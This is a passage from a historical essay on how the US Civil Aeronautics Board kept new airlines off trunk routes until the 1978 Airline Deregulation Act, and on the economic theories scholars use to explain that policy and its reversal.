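That inquiry led the Board to end discounts for young people and families. During the 1960s the Board had let airlines sell half-price standby tickets to young people, hoping to fill empty seats and win new customers. When a Board examiner found these fares discriminatory in 1969, students sent in thousands of letters and petitions, and the Board kept the fares. It reversed that decision in December 1972, after finding that many of these passengers would have paid more and that the airlines had used the extra traffic as a reason to add flights. The Board expected that ending the discounts would allow lower fares for everyone else. But by the time the last discounts ended on June 1, 1974, after the 1973 oil embargo, fuel prices and inflation had ruled out a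 general reduction.

Grisinger argues that disputes like this one help explain why so few people wanted the Board's regulation to continue. Most of the letter-writers, though, wanted to keep their cheap tickets and were not asking the Board to license new airlines. Their anger gave politicians a reason to look at fares, but someone still had to link high fares to the Board's exclusion of new airlines.

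### The Senate hearings of 1975

Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, made that connection in early 1975 at hearings of his subcommittee on administrative practice. According to Ascik, Kennedy called the hearings because new Board guidelines would have ended cheap charter fares across the Atlantic. Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, organised the evidence. In *Air Transportation Deregulation*, Bailey, an economist who served on the Board from 1977, lists the three questions the hearings addressed: whether the Board's fares were too high, whether it had blocked entry, and whether reform would hurt small communities.

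The subcommittee examined the usual explanations for California's low fares one at a time. The FAA presented data showing that weather added nothing to the cost of flying in the north-east. The subcommittee compared two routes with similar traffic, Los Angeles to San Francisco with about 915,000 passengers and Boston to Washington with 981,000. It asked the airlines' trade association to explain the difference in fares, but on most routes the association could account for only about $6 of a gap of $20 to $30.

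The subcommittee made two findings on entry, about the lack of any new trunk carrier since 1938 and about the route moratorium of the early 1970s. The second was probably more damaging, because the Board could say that newcomers had lost on the evidence when it held hearings, but not when it had decided in advance not to hear their applications.

*Competition in the Airlines* (Kennedy, Casey and colleagues, 1977), a panel discussion between supporters and opponents of reform, returns to the question of small communities. The airlines had long defended high fares on busy routes by saying that they subsidised other routes. Kennedy said he had asked them which routes subsidised which and had received no credible answer. Economists and investigators then examined several airlines' books and found no significant cross-subsidy. Kennedy was not neutral by then, but the airlines had the figures and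 could have published them.

The Board responded to the hearings by setting up a task force, which came out in favour of deregulation, according to Ascik. The task force's discussion of the subject ran to more than 400 pages, according to Heymsfeld's *Deregulation of Air Transportation Under the Aviation Act of 1975* (1976). Kennedy's subcommittee also recommended deregulation in its report of January 1976.

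Kennedy was a liberal, but his case appealed to conservatives too. In a speech in December 1975, he said the country's economic problems had arisen "under the guidance of federal agencies" rather than from unbridled competition. Reason's *The Curious Politics of Deregulation* praised him for it and rated his efforts to bring competition into regulated industries above those of almost anyone else in Washington.

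### President Ford's bill

Gerald Ford's Republican administration was already preparing a bill to reform airline regulation. Paul O'Neill, deputy director of Ford's budget office, described it in a September 1975 memorandum to Ford (White House, *Airline Regulatory Reform Legislation*, 1975) as the last of three transport bills, after those on railroads and trucking, and the most visible because it affected ticket prices. The changes would be phased in over five years to answer critics who predicted chaos, and none would begin before 1977. Ford approved the bill on October 8.

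The White House's *Aviation Act of 1975* (1975) contained several clauses on entry:

- The Board would have to encourage new airlines and rely as far as possible on competition.
- It would have to schedule a hearing within 60 days of an application and normally decide within ten months. If it missed the deadline, the applicant would receive the route automatically.
- Any fit airline could fly between two cities that had no nonstop service from a licensed airline.
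- Airlines flying only aircraft with fewer than 56 seats would need no route certificate. The limit at the time was 30 seats.
- From 1978 a licensed airline could sell or lease a route to any fit airline.
- From 1981 existing airlines, including the larger intrastate ones, could add flights in any market they liked. The largest could grow in this way by about 5 percent a year and the others by about 10 percent.

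The deadlines alone would have made a great difference. TWA had once waited almost eight years for the first conference on its application to serve Denver. Under Ford's bill, it would have had the route within about a year unless the Board acted. But the bill kept the need test, so a new company that wanted to fly jets between New York and Chicago would still have had to prove that the public required another airline, unless it could buy the route from an airline that already had it. Only airlines already in business would have gained the right to expand from 1981.

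Congress did not pass the bill. The Senate Commerce Committee began hearings on it in April 1976. Kennedy introduced a stronger bill in May, and Howard Cannon, a Nevada Democrat, introduced his own in September. Cannon later led the Senate's work on the subject as chairman of its aviation subcommittee, and in 1977 he and Kennedy combined their bills.

### Supporters and opponents

In June 1976 the Board also sent Congress a limited bill to reduce its own power. John Robson, its chairman from 1975 to 1977, had come to believe that the law gave airlines no reason to compete on price. He explained on the panel with Kennedy that two airlines sharing a route have little to gain from cutting fares if other airlines can't easily enter it.

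Most trunk carriers opposed reform. FEE reports that airline officials initially testified that deregulation would bankrupt Eastern, Pan American and TWA within months. An industry spokesman said the airlines wanted more freedom over fares but not over routes. That would have let them set their own fares within limits while the Board kept newcomers out.

American's president, Albert Casey, argued against reform in Kennedy and colleagues. He predicted that free competition would waste at least a billion gallons of fuel in its first year, as airlines crowded onto the same routes. Robson replied that anyone may open a drugstore on any street corner, yet people do so only where they expect to make money. Lamar Muse, president of the Texas intrastate airline Southwest, added that no sensible newcomer would enter a route at the fares already charged there, because that would only divide the same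 passengers among more airlines. A newcomer had to charge less and attract people who were not flying at all, as Southwest had done. Casey's prediction fit the Board's system, in which airlines could add flights but not cut fares, better than the one the reformers proposed.

The lenders' objections were harder to dismiss. Casey said that five insurance companies had once financed at least 85 percent of the country's airliners but would no longer lend while the law was uncertain. American needed $2.5 billion over eight years for new aircraft, and another $1.4 billion to replace aircraft too noisy to meet new rules. Airports also worried, because they borrowed against long leases with licensed airlines. American's own directors had balked at a 20-year lease worth $46 million because they did not know whether the airline would still be serving that city.

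Robson answered that investors had lost interest long before anyone proposed reform. The industry had earned the 12 percent return the Board allowed only once in 25 years, and between 1969 and about 1975 only a few airlines had attracted any private investment. Casey himself said that the most important thing was to pass some law and end the uncertainty, which was as much a reason for quick reform as against reform.

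Small cities feared that airlines would leave once the Board could no longer make them stay. Kennedy pointed out that a third of the communities served by licensed airlines had lost that service over the previous fifteen years, while regulation was in force. Edwin Colodny, president of Allegheny, the largest local service carrier, replied that half of the 157 places dropped between 1962 and 1976 had produced fewer than five passengers a day. This was a fair defence of the airlines, but also an admission that the Board had not kept service going in very small places.

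Colodny had a better argument about fares. The Board based them on distance, although it costs less per passenger to fly a busy route than a quiet one of the same length. If competition brought fares closer to costs, people on quiet routes would pay more. He expected reform to lower fares on only part of the system. Kennedy preferred to pay airlines directly to serve small cities, so that the public could see what the service cost.

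The airline employees' unions also opposed the change. Kennedy told the panel that the low-fare intrastate airlines had the same unions as the trunk carriers and paid their pilots and mechanics the same wages, but workers could still lose their jobs if their employer shrank or failed. A Senate committee later tried to win the unions over with up to three years of compensation for experienced workers who lost their jobs because of the change.

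Ford and his successor, Jimmy Carter, supported deregulation, as did members of both parties in Congress, a wide range of consumer and public interest groups, and the intrastate airlines that hoped to expand. In September 1976 United broke with the other trunk carriers. According to FEE, United blamed the Board for instability and said that it did not fear deregulation. FEE also says that Continental and Airwest, a local service carrier, had changed sides by June 1977.

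United was the largest airline, with about a fifth of the market, and the Board had often given the best new routes to smaller or weaker airlines. United probably expected to gain more from choosing its own routes than it would lose to newcomers. Most of the industry still preferred the existing law but lost. Levine (1981), in *Revisionism Revised?*, points out that theories of regulatory capture do not explain this outcome well.

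### The cargo law of 1977

Freight was the first part of the industry freed from the Board's control. The Board had licensed no new all-cargo airline since 1956 and had largely confined the existing ones to their original routes. Federal Express, which had started under the exemption for small aircraft, could carry no more than 7,500 pounds per plane, while a Boeing 727 could carry 40,000. On its busiest routes, it flew several small jets in place of one large one. In 1975 it asked to fly five larger aircraft, and the Board refused. Federal Express's chairman, Frederick Smith, testified at a House hearing on air cargo. The hearing record also includes a Board order on the company's exemption.

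In June 1976 Robson's Board proposed ending its economic control of all-cargo flights, which went further than Kennedy or Ford had suggested. Existing cargo airlines would be able to enter any route immediately, and new companies would be able to do so a year later.

By late 1977 the bill covering both cargo and passengers had stalled. According to Bailey, the cargo part could go ahead without the rest because the cargo airlines all wanted it and the passenger airlines took no position on it. Lawyers for Federal Express and Flying Tiger worked closely with congressional committees. The passenger airlines also carried freight, in the holds of their aircraft, but they were busy fighting over the passenger bill. Cannon moved the cargo provisions into a separate measure, which Carter signed on November 9, 1977.

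Federal Express began buying much larger aircraft, and its shipments grew by 38 percent in 1978, compared with 15 percent the year before. The chaos some had predicted did not occur. Congress now had a national example in addition to those from California and Texas, although freight was an easier case because no town risked losing its only passenger flights.

### Kahn opens routes under the old law

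Alfred Kahn became chairman of the Board in the summer of 1977. He was an economist who had written a leading work on regulation and run New York State's utility commission. Bailey joined him as a member, and Michael Levine, whose 1965 article had compared fares in California and the north-east, joined the senior staff.

Kahn (1978), in *Applying Economics to an Imperfect World*, recalls that he first planned to move slowly because he did not want to alarm Congress or the lenders, and he thought airlines protected for forty years needed time to prepare. More than 600 route applications were waiting when he arrived at the Board, but only a handful promised lower fares. The rest came from companies that wanted to join an existing route at the existing fare. Past experience suggested that approving them would produce more flights and emptier planes, so Kahn wanted to free fares and entry together.

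The Board could loosen its control of fares more easily than its control of entry. It stopped blocking most discounts, and within a year airlines were offering many kinds of cheap ticket. Entry took longer because the Board still had to apply the need test case by case and hear every existing airline that objected. Kahn worried that by letting the licensed airlines cut fares first, the Board might have helped them win the customers whom the charter airlines had hoped to attract with cheap scheduled flights.

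To speed up entry, the Board changed its procedure. It chose airports that airlines were neglecting in favour of others nearby, announced that it intended to let any airline fly from them, and told objectors, including the existing airlines, to "show cause" why it should not. The new licences were "permissive", meaning that airlines did not have to use them, so the Board no longer had to work out how many airlines a route could support.

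Chicago's Midway Airport, which was almost unused, was the main test. Midway Airlines, a company that existed only on paper, and Midway Southwest, an affiliate of the Texas airline, applied to fly from there to several midwestern cities at about half the usual fare. The Board took almost two years to process their applications, even under faster procedures. Meanwhile, other airlines applied for the same routes, and airlines already serving Chicago promised to match the low fares.

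Several civic groups asked the Board to give one or both newcomers the sole right to use Midway for a year or two. They argued that the large airlines would otherwise drive the newcomers out and then go back to O'Hare, the city's main airport. Kahn took this seriously. The Board's licensing process had made the newcomers publish their plans and then wait while their licensed rivals copied them, without the protection a patent gives an inventor who makes an idea public. But the Board was not convinced that the service needed a monopoly to get started.

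On July 12, 1978, the Board licensed all the applicants on six routes from Midway and proposed to open another 17. Kahn reasoned that established airlines might be able to flood six routes with flights to keep the newcomers out, but would struggle to do so on 23. Midway Airlines had insisted that it could not start without exclusive rights, but its marketing chief welcomed the decision and said it would be harder for the big airlines to catch the company "in a bigger fishbowl".

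The Board made a similar proposal for Oakland, California. Kahn noted that most passengers at both airports would be flying there and back, so an airline with no connecting routes would be at little disadvantage, unlike Dixie in 1941.

Midway Airlines and Midway Southwest, whose applications the Board decided in a single case, appear to have been the first newcomers it licensed to compete directly with the trunk carriers. Neither became a trunk carrier in the old sense, since they were licensed only for short routes from a single airport. Kahn calls Colonial Airlines, which the Board approved later that summer, the third wholly new airline of the year.

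Colonial, unrelated to the old trunk carrier of the same name, wanted to link Morristown, New Jersey, with Washington and Boston. A judge at the Board agreed that the public needed the service but advised against licensing the airline, because its aircraft would carry at most 56 people and might take landing slots at Washington's crowded National Airport from much larger ones. The Board licensed Colonial anyway and began talks with the FAA about better ways to allocate slots, preferably by charging more at busy hours. By September 1978 the Board had licensed five newcomers in two months and adopted a policy of approving every applicant.

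By then Kahn had given up on gradual change. Some airlines told him that they could survive full deregulation but not if routes were opened slowly, one after another. Continental, which had no routes east of Chicago, feared that newcomers would crowd into the few western routes that earned most of its profits while it waited for permission to expand elsewhere. Airlines also warned that as long as a certificate could keep others out, they would apply for more routes than they needed and run unprofitable flights to hold on to them. Kahn chose to open routes so quickly that nobody would expect a certificate to be worth anything.

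Kahn admitted that the courts might not accept such a broad reading of the 1938 need test. Even so, the policy led more and more airlines to conclude that they would be better off without the Board if it was no longer going to protect them. Kahn had not planned this, though he wished he could claim he had.

### The Airline Deregulation Act

The Senate Commerce Committee approved its version of the Kennedy–Cannon bill in October 1977 by 11 votes to 2, after eighteen drafting sessions. Congress passed the final Act a year later, and Carter signed it in late October 1978, more than three months after the Midway decision. A comparison of the entry rules shows that the Act was simpler than the committee's bill and, in one important respect, more favourable to newcomers. The first column follows the text of Ford's bill, and the second follows Ascik's summary of the committee's bill.

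| | Ford's bill, 1975 | Senate committee's bill, 1977 | Act of 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for most new routes | The public requires the service | The service is consistent with the public convenience and necessity | Same as the committee's bill |
| Who had to prove it | The applicant | The applicant | Opponents had to prove the opposite |
| Entry without that test | Limited growth in any market from 1981 | One new route a year from 1979, two from 1981 | One new route a year, 1979–1981 |
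| Routes an airline could shield from such entry | None, but no such entry before 1981 | Three in 1979, with extra protection for all but the five largest airlines | One a year |

The change in the burden of proof affected more applications than any other change. An airline that wanted to join three others on a route now had to show only that it was fit, and inconclusive evidence about the market worked in its favour instead of against it. The committee's bill had kept the burden on the applicant, although it specified that a service was not contrary to the public interest merely because it took business from another airline.

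Automatic entry was for airlines that already had a substantial business, including the larger intrastate ones. Each airline could choose one route a year, and the Board had to approve it if the airline was fit. The Act also let airlines claim routes that others held but did not fly. According to Ascik, an estimated 85 percent of all certificated routes were dormant, most of them short. Many of the barriers to newcomers on these routes had not protected any airline's traffic.

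For small cities, Congress replaced a subsidy based on the airline's needs with one based on the community's needs. Places with a licensed airline received a ten-year guarantee of essential service. If the last airline wanted to leave, the Board could make it stay until another airline took over, and could pay for the service if necessary. Airlines therefore no longer needed protection on their profitable routes to serve the unprofitable ones.

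The Act set dates for ending the Board's remaining powers. The Board lost control of domestic entry on December 31, 1981. After that, an airline needed only to show that it was fit and to hold an FAA safety certificate, a requirement the Act left in place. The Act ended fare control on January 1, 1983, though Bailey dates this to two years after the end of entry control. The Board closed at the start of 1985, when the Transportation Department took over the small-city subsidy and international negotiations.

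## Why the Board kept newcomers out

In the summer of 1978 the Board licensed five newcomers in two months, under the same law it had used for almost forty years to keep newcomers off the main routes. Any explanation of the refusals therefore has to be consistent with the Board's reversal under an unchanged law. Scholars' explanations differ mainly on whether the Board was trying to serve the public, the airlines or the politicians it depended on.

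### Protecting the public from competition

The oldest explanation, known as the public-interest theory, is that the Board kept newcomers out for the reasons it gave in its opinions. Under this theory, Congress regulates an industry when an unregulated market serves the public badly, and an expert agency then corrects the fault. The supposed fault in air travel was the "destructive competition" that the airlines had warned about in the 1930s. The industry was also young and depended partly on government money, so an airline's failure looked like a public loss.

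Levine thinks Congress sincerely believed this in 1938. During the Depression, competition had produced low prices and many bankruptcies. New companies kept trying to enter the airline business although it was losing money. This looked foolish at the time, but they may have expected a new technology to do well once the Depression ended. Congress also had little experience of what regulation could do to a competitive industry. It had begun regulating trucking only three years earlier, and the railroads had overbuilt so heavily that it was hard to tell whether regulation was enriching them.

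Pat McCarran, who managed the bill in the Senate, denied that it would freeze the industry. In a speech that Levine quotes, he said that if enough people wanted to fly between Chicago and Salt Lake City, the new agency could license another airline alongside United. But he promised the industry's pioneers an advantage, and he did not say whether the second airline would be a new company or another pioneer. The Board later licensed a second airline on many routes, and almost always chose a pioneer.

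Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, argues that the public-interest theory assumed that markets are fragile and that regulating them costs almost nothing. About fifteen years of research had undermined both assumptions. Economists had not found that governments mainly regulated monopolistic industries or industries that harmed outsiders, and few who had studied airlines thought the business required the government to control fares and entry.

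Fear of ruinous competition is a reason to limit the number of airlines on a route, but not to prefer an established airline to a new one. When the Board chose Pennsylvania-Central over Dixie in 1941, it had already decided that the route should have another airline. The case for protecting a young industry also stopped applying long before the policy ended, since by 1969 the trunk carriers were taking in more than $5 billion a year from domestic passengers.

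The shortage of subsidy money better explains some of the early refusals, since a newcomer could add to the government's bill for mail pay. It also helps explain why the Board gave good routes to weak trunk carriers. But saving money is unlikely to have been the Board's main aim, because it licensed two dozen feeder airlines that depended on subsidies while refusing other companies that asked for none.

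A policy can start with a public purpose and continue after the reasons for it have gone. Posner suggests this might happen because Congress creates an agency when it is interested in a problem, then supervises the agency less as other problems take up its limited time. Congress did pay little attention to the need test for long periods. It kept the test when it rewrote the aviation law in 1958, and Kennedy did not hold his hearings on the Board until 1975.

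### Bernstein's theory of capture

By the 1950s political scientists were arguing that agencies often ended up serving the industries they were supposed to control. Marver Bernstein argued in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) that an agency may begin with a public purpose, but over time it comes under the industry's influence and starts to protect it. This process is now usually called regulatory capture.

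An industry can capture its regulators without bribing them. Levine repeats a story told by an anonymous regulator about a man from Indianapolis who joins a commission in Washington. He was a person of some importance at home, but in Washington nobody has heard of him or cares what he does, except for a group of charming and well-informed people who work for the companies he regulates and "who recognize his true worth".

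Bernstein's theory predicts that an agency will grow more protective as it ages, but the Board's early history does not fit this well. In 1941, less than three years after Congress created it, the Board said it saw "no inherent desirability" in having more airlines. Its language became friendlier to competition in 1943. Some later decisions look more like capture. In 1976, for example, the Board dismissed an application from World Airways, a charter airline, under a rule that Congress had written to protect charter airlines. But by then the Board had been refusing newcomers for 35 years.

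Posner also objected that the theory does not explain why an industry strong enough to take over an agency could not have prevented its creation, or obtained a friendly one from the start. The airlines had lobbied for regulation, so they had no hostile agency to take over. His other objection was that the theory does not predict which companies will win when an industry is divided. The trunk carriers and the local service carriers wanted different things, and the Board sided with each at different times. At first it made the local service carriers stop at every town to protect the trunk carriers' traffic, but from 1966 it let them fly nonstop on many of the trunk carriers' routes.

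### Stigler and the value of closed entry

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, went further than Bernstein. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". On this view, the regulation does not begin with a public purpose that the industry later corrupts.

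Stigler's reasoning starts with the time and money needed to take part in politics. A law that adds $5 to the price of a ticket may be worth millions of dollars to an airline but costs an occasional traveller very little. The airline has good reason to study the law, hire lobbyists and support helpful politicians. The traveller would spend more than $5 worth of time just finding out who was responsible. A few companies can therefore defeat millions of customers who each have little at stake.

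An industry can ask the government for a subsidy, protection from new competitors, restrictions on substitute products (or help for complementary ones), or control of prices. Stigler notes that the domestic airlines had received $1.5 billion in airmail subsidies by 1968 and also supported federal spending on airports. But he thought an industry would usually prefer protection from new competitors to cash, because cash attracts newcomers who want a share. If ten airlines divide a subsidy of $100 million, each gets $10 million, but that falls to $5 million if the money attracts ten more. Limiting the number of licences keeps the existing airlines' shares from being diluted in this way.

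As Posner points out, the Board paid the airlines subsidies for years, and its control of entry stopped the money from attracting new companies. He adds that a government can protect a subsidy more simply, by paying it only to firms that existed on a certain date. So closed entry must have benefited the airlines in other ways too, most obviously by keeping low-fare competitors away.

Stigler mentions the Board's refusals only once, noting that it had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. The claim is accurate and scholars have often repeated it, but it only illustrates his theory. The Board could have compiled the same record if it sincerely feared ruinous competition, or if the airlines had captured it after a good start. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know what the airlines did to obtain protection and whether less influential industries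 failed to get similar treatment.

Stigler did run statistical tests, but on state limits on truck weights and on occupational licensing. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that even these tests do not rule out a public purpose. For example, Stigler found that states where railroads carried freight over longer distances allowed heavier trucks, and concluded that the railroads fought trucks hardest on short hauls. But those states may also have had fewer people, so heavy trucks would have done less harm there. Posner, who preferred Stigler's approach to its rivals, complained that it was so "spongy" that almost any observation could be made to fit it.

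Stigler also thought that politics would stop an industry from getting everything it wanted, and this part of his article fits the Board better than the sentence about trunk lines does. He expected small firms to get more than their share, hearings to cause expensive delays, and powerful outsiders to demand favours. The Board gave valuable routes to the weaker trunk carriers, took years over its cases, and kept adding stops at towns with hardly any passengers. Stigler took his examples from oil, natural gas, television and railroads, so the Board provides some independent support for these predictions.

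### Cross-subsidy as a hidden tax

The Board tried to make airlines fly routes that lost money, which is odd if regulation exists to make airlines richer. Posner (1971), in *Taxation by Regulation*, explained such services by treating regulation as a kind of tax. The regulator lets a company overcharge some customers and expects it to spend the proceeds on serving others at a loss. The overcharged customers bear the tax, although no legislature has voted for it.

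Suppose an airline carries 1,000 people a day on a busy route. Each passenger costs it $50 and pays $60, so it makes $10,000 a day. It also carries 100 people a day on a quiet route, where each passenger costs it $150 and pays $50, so it loses the same amount. If a newcomer enters the busy route and charges $52, the first airline must cut its fare or lose passengers, and either way it can no longer cover its loss on the quiet route. A regulator who wants to keep the quiet route open without spending public money therefore has to keep the newcomer out.

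This explains several features of the 1938 Act that a pure airline cartel would not have wanted, including the rule that an airline needed permission to abandon a route. It also suggests why politicians might have liked the system, since a member of Congress could help a town keep its flights without asking taxpayers for more money. Chakravorti and Spiegel, who apply Posner's theory to the protection of regulated monopolies, note that a regulator might also make such a transfer for less political reasons, such as fairness or a wish for everyone to have service.

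According to the summary of RAND's *The demise of the cross-subsidy concept in U.S. domestic air transportation*, the Board had long tried to use "excess" profits from lucrative routes to support unprofitable ones, a policy it reversed in 1974 in an opinion in its fare inquiry. It is much less clear that the policy worked. Kennedy's investigators found no significant cross-subsidy in the airlines' accounts. Airlines had used up much of the potential profit on busy routes by flying empty seats, and the Board had moved dozens of small cities from the trunk carriers to local service carriers, which received direct subsidies.

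The timing also suggests that cross-subsidy was not the main reason for keeping newcomers out. If it had been, the Board should have become more willing to license them after it gave up cross-subsidy in 1974. But the route moratorium was still in force then, and in January 1976 the Board refused even to consider World Airways' $89 fare.

### Peltzman's model of political support

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, turned Stigler's argument into a mathematical model in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) and reached a somewhat different conclusion. In his model, the regulator wants as much political support as possible and can get it from both customers and companies. Peltzman writes this support as M(p, π), where p is the price and π is the industry's profit. A higher price loses support among customers, and a higher profit gains it from the industry.

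The regulator cannot choose p and π separately, because profit depends on the price. Write this relationship as π = f(p). Profit is zero at the competitive price, where the price just covers costs, then rises until it reaches a maximum at the monopoly price. Let *a* be the support that the regulator loses by raising the price by a dollar, and *b* the support it gains from an extra dollar of profit. If f′(p) is the extra profit from raising the price by a dollar, the total change in support is:

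*b × f′(p) − a*

The regulator should raise the price while this is positive and stop when it reaches zero, which happens when:

*f′(p) = a ÷ b*

Since *a* and *b* are both positive, f′(p) must be positive too, so the industry would earn more at a higher price. The regulator therefore sets the price below the monopoly price, where f′(p) is zero. A small cut from the monopoly price costs the industry almost nothing but still pleases customers, so a regulator who cares at all about customers will make it.

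The other half of the result, that the price is above the competitive level, also assumes that the first dollar added to the competitive price gains the regulator more support from the industry than it loses among customers. If customers were angry enough about any increase, the regulator would leave the price at the competitive level.

For example, suppose a flight costs an airline $20 per passenger, and 100 − p people a day buy a ticket at a fare of p dollars. The regulator gains one unit of support for each dollar of daily profit and loses 40 units for each dollar the fare is above $20.

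| Fare | Passengers | Profit | Support lost among customers | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (competitive) | 80 | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| $30 | 70 | $700 | 400 | 300 |
| $40 | 60 | $1,200 | 800 | 400 |
| $50 | 50 | $1,500 | 1,200 | 300 |
| $60 (monopoly) | 40 | $1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |

In Peltzman's model, if the regulator sets a fare of $40 and a newcomer could make money charging $30, the regulator also has to control entry to maintain the fare. This gives the regulator a reason to close the industry to newcomers even when it does not simply do what the airlines want.

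The trunk carriers' low profits are only weak evidence against this theory, because the Board may have wanted to help the airlines but lacked the power. In the model, high fares are worth the political opposition they provoke because they make the industry profitable and grateful. The airlines spent much of the money on extra flights, so high fares annoyed passengers but helped the airlines much less than they could have. A regulator that wanted to please the airlines should have limited the number of flights, but the 1938 Act did not allow the Board to restrict schedules.

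Posner wondered whether the gap in the Board's powers was a political bargain, since competition through newer aircraft and extra flights benefited aircraft manufacturers. But he noted that high fares also reduced the number of people who flew, so the manufacturers might have sold as many aircraft without the Board.

Peltzman tested a different prediction, about how fares varied with distance. Longer flights cost less per mile, and he expected a regulator to spread that saving among all passengers, so that fares would exceed costs by a larger percentage as distance increased. An ordinary monopolist would also charge higher margins on longer flights, where cars and trains compete less. But beyond about 600 miles airlines had little competition from ground travel, so a monopolist's margins should stop rising.

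Using Keeler's cost estimates for 29 routes, Peltzman found that in 1968 the ratio of fare to cost rose by about 12 percent each time the distance doubled, at the same rate above and below 600 miles. His theory had predicted this pattern. By 1974 it had disappeared. The Board had let fares on the shortest flights more than double while holding increases on the longest to less than 30 percent, so that fares followed costs closely. Peltzman admitted that his model offered no insight into the change and joked that the Board was sacrificing political support "to the ghost of Pareto", the economist after whom a standard definition of efficiency is named.

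Even the 1968 result concerns fares, not entry. The model's most useful prediction about entry is that regulators will favour companies more in bad times and customers more in good times. Congress passed the 1938 Act during the Depression, and the Board stopped hearing most route cases in the early 1970s, when traffic growth had slowed and the airlines had too many seats.

The model is also consistent with the growth of the local service carriers, since a regulator seeking support has reason to share its favours. But it does not predict which carriers will receive them. The nonskeds had cheap fares, friends in the Senate and thousands of satisfied passengers, yet the Board restricted them while it gave the local carriers better routes and larger subsidies. Explaining the difference would require knowing how a regulator divides the gains, a question Peltzman deliberately left aside.

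### Two explanations of deregulation

The deregulation of 1978 is a problem for every theory that treats regulation as a service to private interests. If the airlines, the Board and Congress all benefited from the system, it is hard to see why the Board and Congress abolished it over the airlines' objections.

Levine argued in 1981 that deregulation was hard to reconcile with theories of regulation based on self-interest. Under Stigler's theory, the winning group should be well organised and well financed. The airlines were both, yet most of them opposed deregulation. The beneficiaries were many occasional travellers with little reason to follow the debate. Frequent business travellers may even have lost, because other passengers had been helping to pay for the convenient schedules they used. Congress and the Board also gave up the power to hand out valuable routes, which self-interested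 politicians and officials should, in theory, have wanted to keep.

One possible answer is that the Board happened to have unusual members, particularly Kahn, a professor who could return to his university. Levine replied that John Robson, who began the change, and Marvin Cohen, who followed Kahn as chairman, were practising lawyers of the kind presidents often appoint to such agencies. Career staff who had doubted the policy also came to support it. He argued that a theory of how agencies behave has little value if an entire agency can behave untypically for four years.

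Levine proposed reviving the public-interest theory but allowing for mistakes. In his account, Congress tried to help the public in 1938 but got it wrong, partly because the airlines persuaded it that competition would ruin them. Over time, researchers found that the policy was wasteful, and low fares in California and Texas made this obvious to non-economists. Congress then corrected its error. Levine held that private interests slowed this process but did not control it.

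Levine conceded that this might sound "painfully quaint". A more serious weakness is that it does little to explain the timing, because any bad policy that survives can be put down to the public not yet having noticed the mistake, and any repeal to the public having noticed. Some forty years is a long time for an error to last, especially when airlines were selling much cheaper tickets in California from 1949. Levine had written the best-known article on those fares and worked for the Board under Kahn, so he knew the events at first hand but also had an obvious reason to think that research had mattered.

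A combination of the theories may explain events better. McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* describes a 1985 book in which Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk argued that industries had captured the agencies, but that politicians then exposed the protectionism through public hearings. Economists supplied the analysis, and presidents appointed reformers such as Kahn. On this account, private interests can explain much of the Board's behaviour before 1975, even if they can't explain what happened afterwards.

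In *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (1989), Peltzman answered the critics by arguing that his theory could predict deregulation, because an industry will stop defending a system that no longer pays. According to Baily's *Summary of the Papers* (1989), Peltzman estimated that until the late 1960s regulation was worth about 10 percent of revenue to the airlines and their employees. Jets then made nonstop service possible on many more routes, the Board let more of the existing airlines compete on long routes, and the share of seats filled fell from 63 percent in the 1950s to 48 percent in the early 1970s. Peltzman thought that by 1978 the companies were getting nothing from regulation, though their unions might still have been benefiting.

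When Peltzman presented the paper, Levine and the economist Roger Noll disputed his evidence. Baily reports that they thought the airlines' gains from regulation were rising when it ended. Kahn's recollection gives them some support. In his lecture *Applications of Economics to an Imperfect World* (1979), he said that the industry had just come out of five or six years of dismal earnings when he took over the Board. If falling returns caused deregulation, they did so after the worst years were over.

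Most trunk carriers were also still fighting to keep the system in 1977, which they would hardly have done if it was worth nothing to them. Peltzman's explanation fits United better, because United had reason to think it could do more without the Board's restrictions. Some of the loss in value was a result of deregulation, not its cause, because Kahn's policy of approving every applicant had made existing certificates worth much less.

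Peltzman's theory fits trucking less well. When Congress deregulated that industry too, regulation was still raising unionised truckers' pay by more than 30 percent, and the gain was growing. According to Baily, Peltzman accepted that trucking did not fit. The theory therefore better explains why the airlines' resistance weakened than why the Board and Congress acted.

### What the law required and what the Board chose

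The 1938 Act made it hard for the Board to admit a newcomer, because the applicant had to prove that its service was needed and existing airlines had the right to object. The Board also had to promote the industry, so even a member who liked competition could reasonably worry that a new airline would harm a weak trunk carrier.

The Board kept the trunk group closed by choice. Congress had set no maximum number of airlines. The Board itself decided that a newcomer needed to offer something special, and that connections and operating experience should count heavily. It also chose which applications to hear together, and in the early 1970s it chose to hear very few. It could have treated the low fares that newcomers offered as a reason to find that the public required their service.

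The change under Kahn is the best evidence that the Board's reading of the need test, rather than the test itself, kept newcomers out. His Board had the same test as its predecessors but read it broadly enough to license newcomers. It did so even though Kahn described having to apply the test case by case while each competitor exercised procedural rights that he traced back "at least to the Magna Carta". The courts might have rejected the broader reading, but earlier Boards had not tried it.

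Much else had changed by 1978, which limits what this comparison can show. The Board had the evidence from California and Texas, and it knew that the president and many members of Congress wanted more competition. A chairman who tried the same policy in 1950 would have had much less support and might have lost in court. The comparison shows that the Act allowed a different policy, but not that any Board could have adopted one at any time.

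The Board most likely kept newcomers out for so long because its members believed in managed competition and worked under a law and a procedure that gave them little reason to change their minds. This belief appears in the Board's first opinions, so it predates any gradual capture by the airlines, and policy changed when the belief did. Subsidies strengthened the belief by making each airline's losses a public expense. The airlines also had influence, but most of what the record shows is open and lawful. They lobbied for the Act in the 1930s and then used the rights it gave them to oppose newcomers.

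Those rights also affected the evidence the Board heard. An airline could send lawyers and accountants to show exactly how much it would lose to a newcomer. People who would have flown at lower fares did not know they belonged to that group, and nobody spoke for them. Levine makes a similar point about the debate in Congress, where the existing service was easy to see and the passengers it priced out were hypothetical. A conscientious Board member could have refused one newcomer after another on the evidence without being under any airline's control.

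Even after the Board changed its mind, it could not act quickly. Kahn had been chairman for about a year before the Board licensed the two newcomers at Midway.

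## New airlines, failures, fares and mergers, 1978–2026

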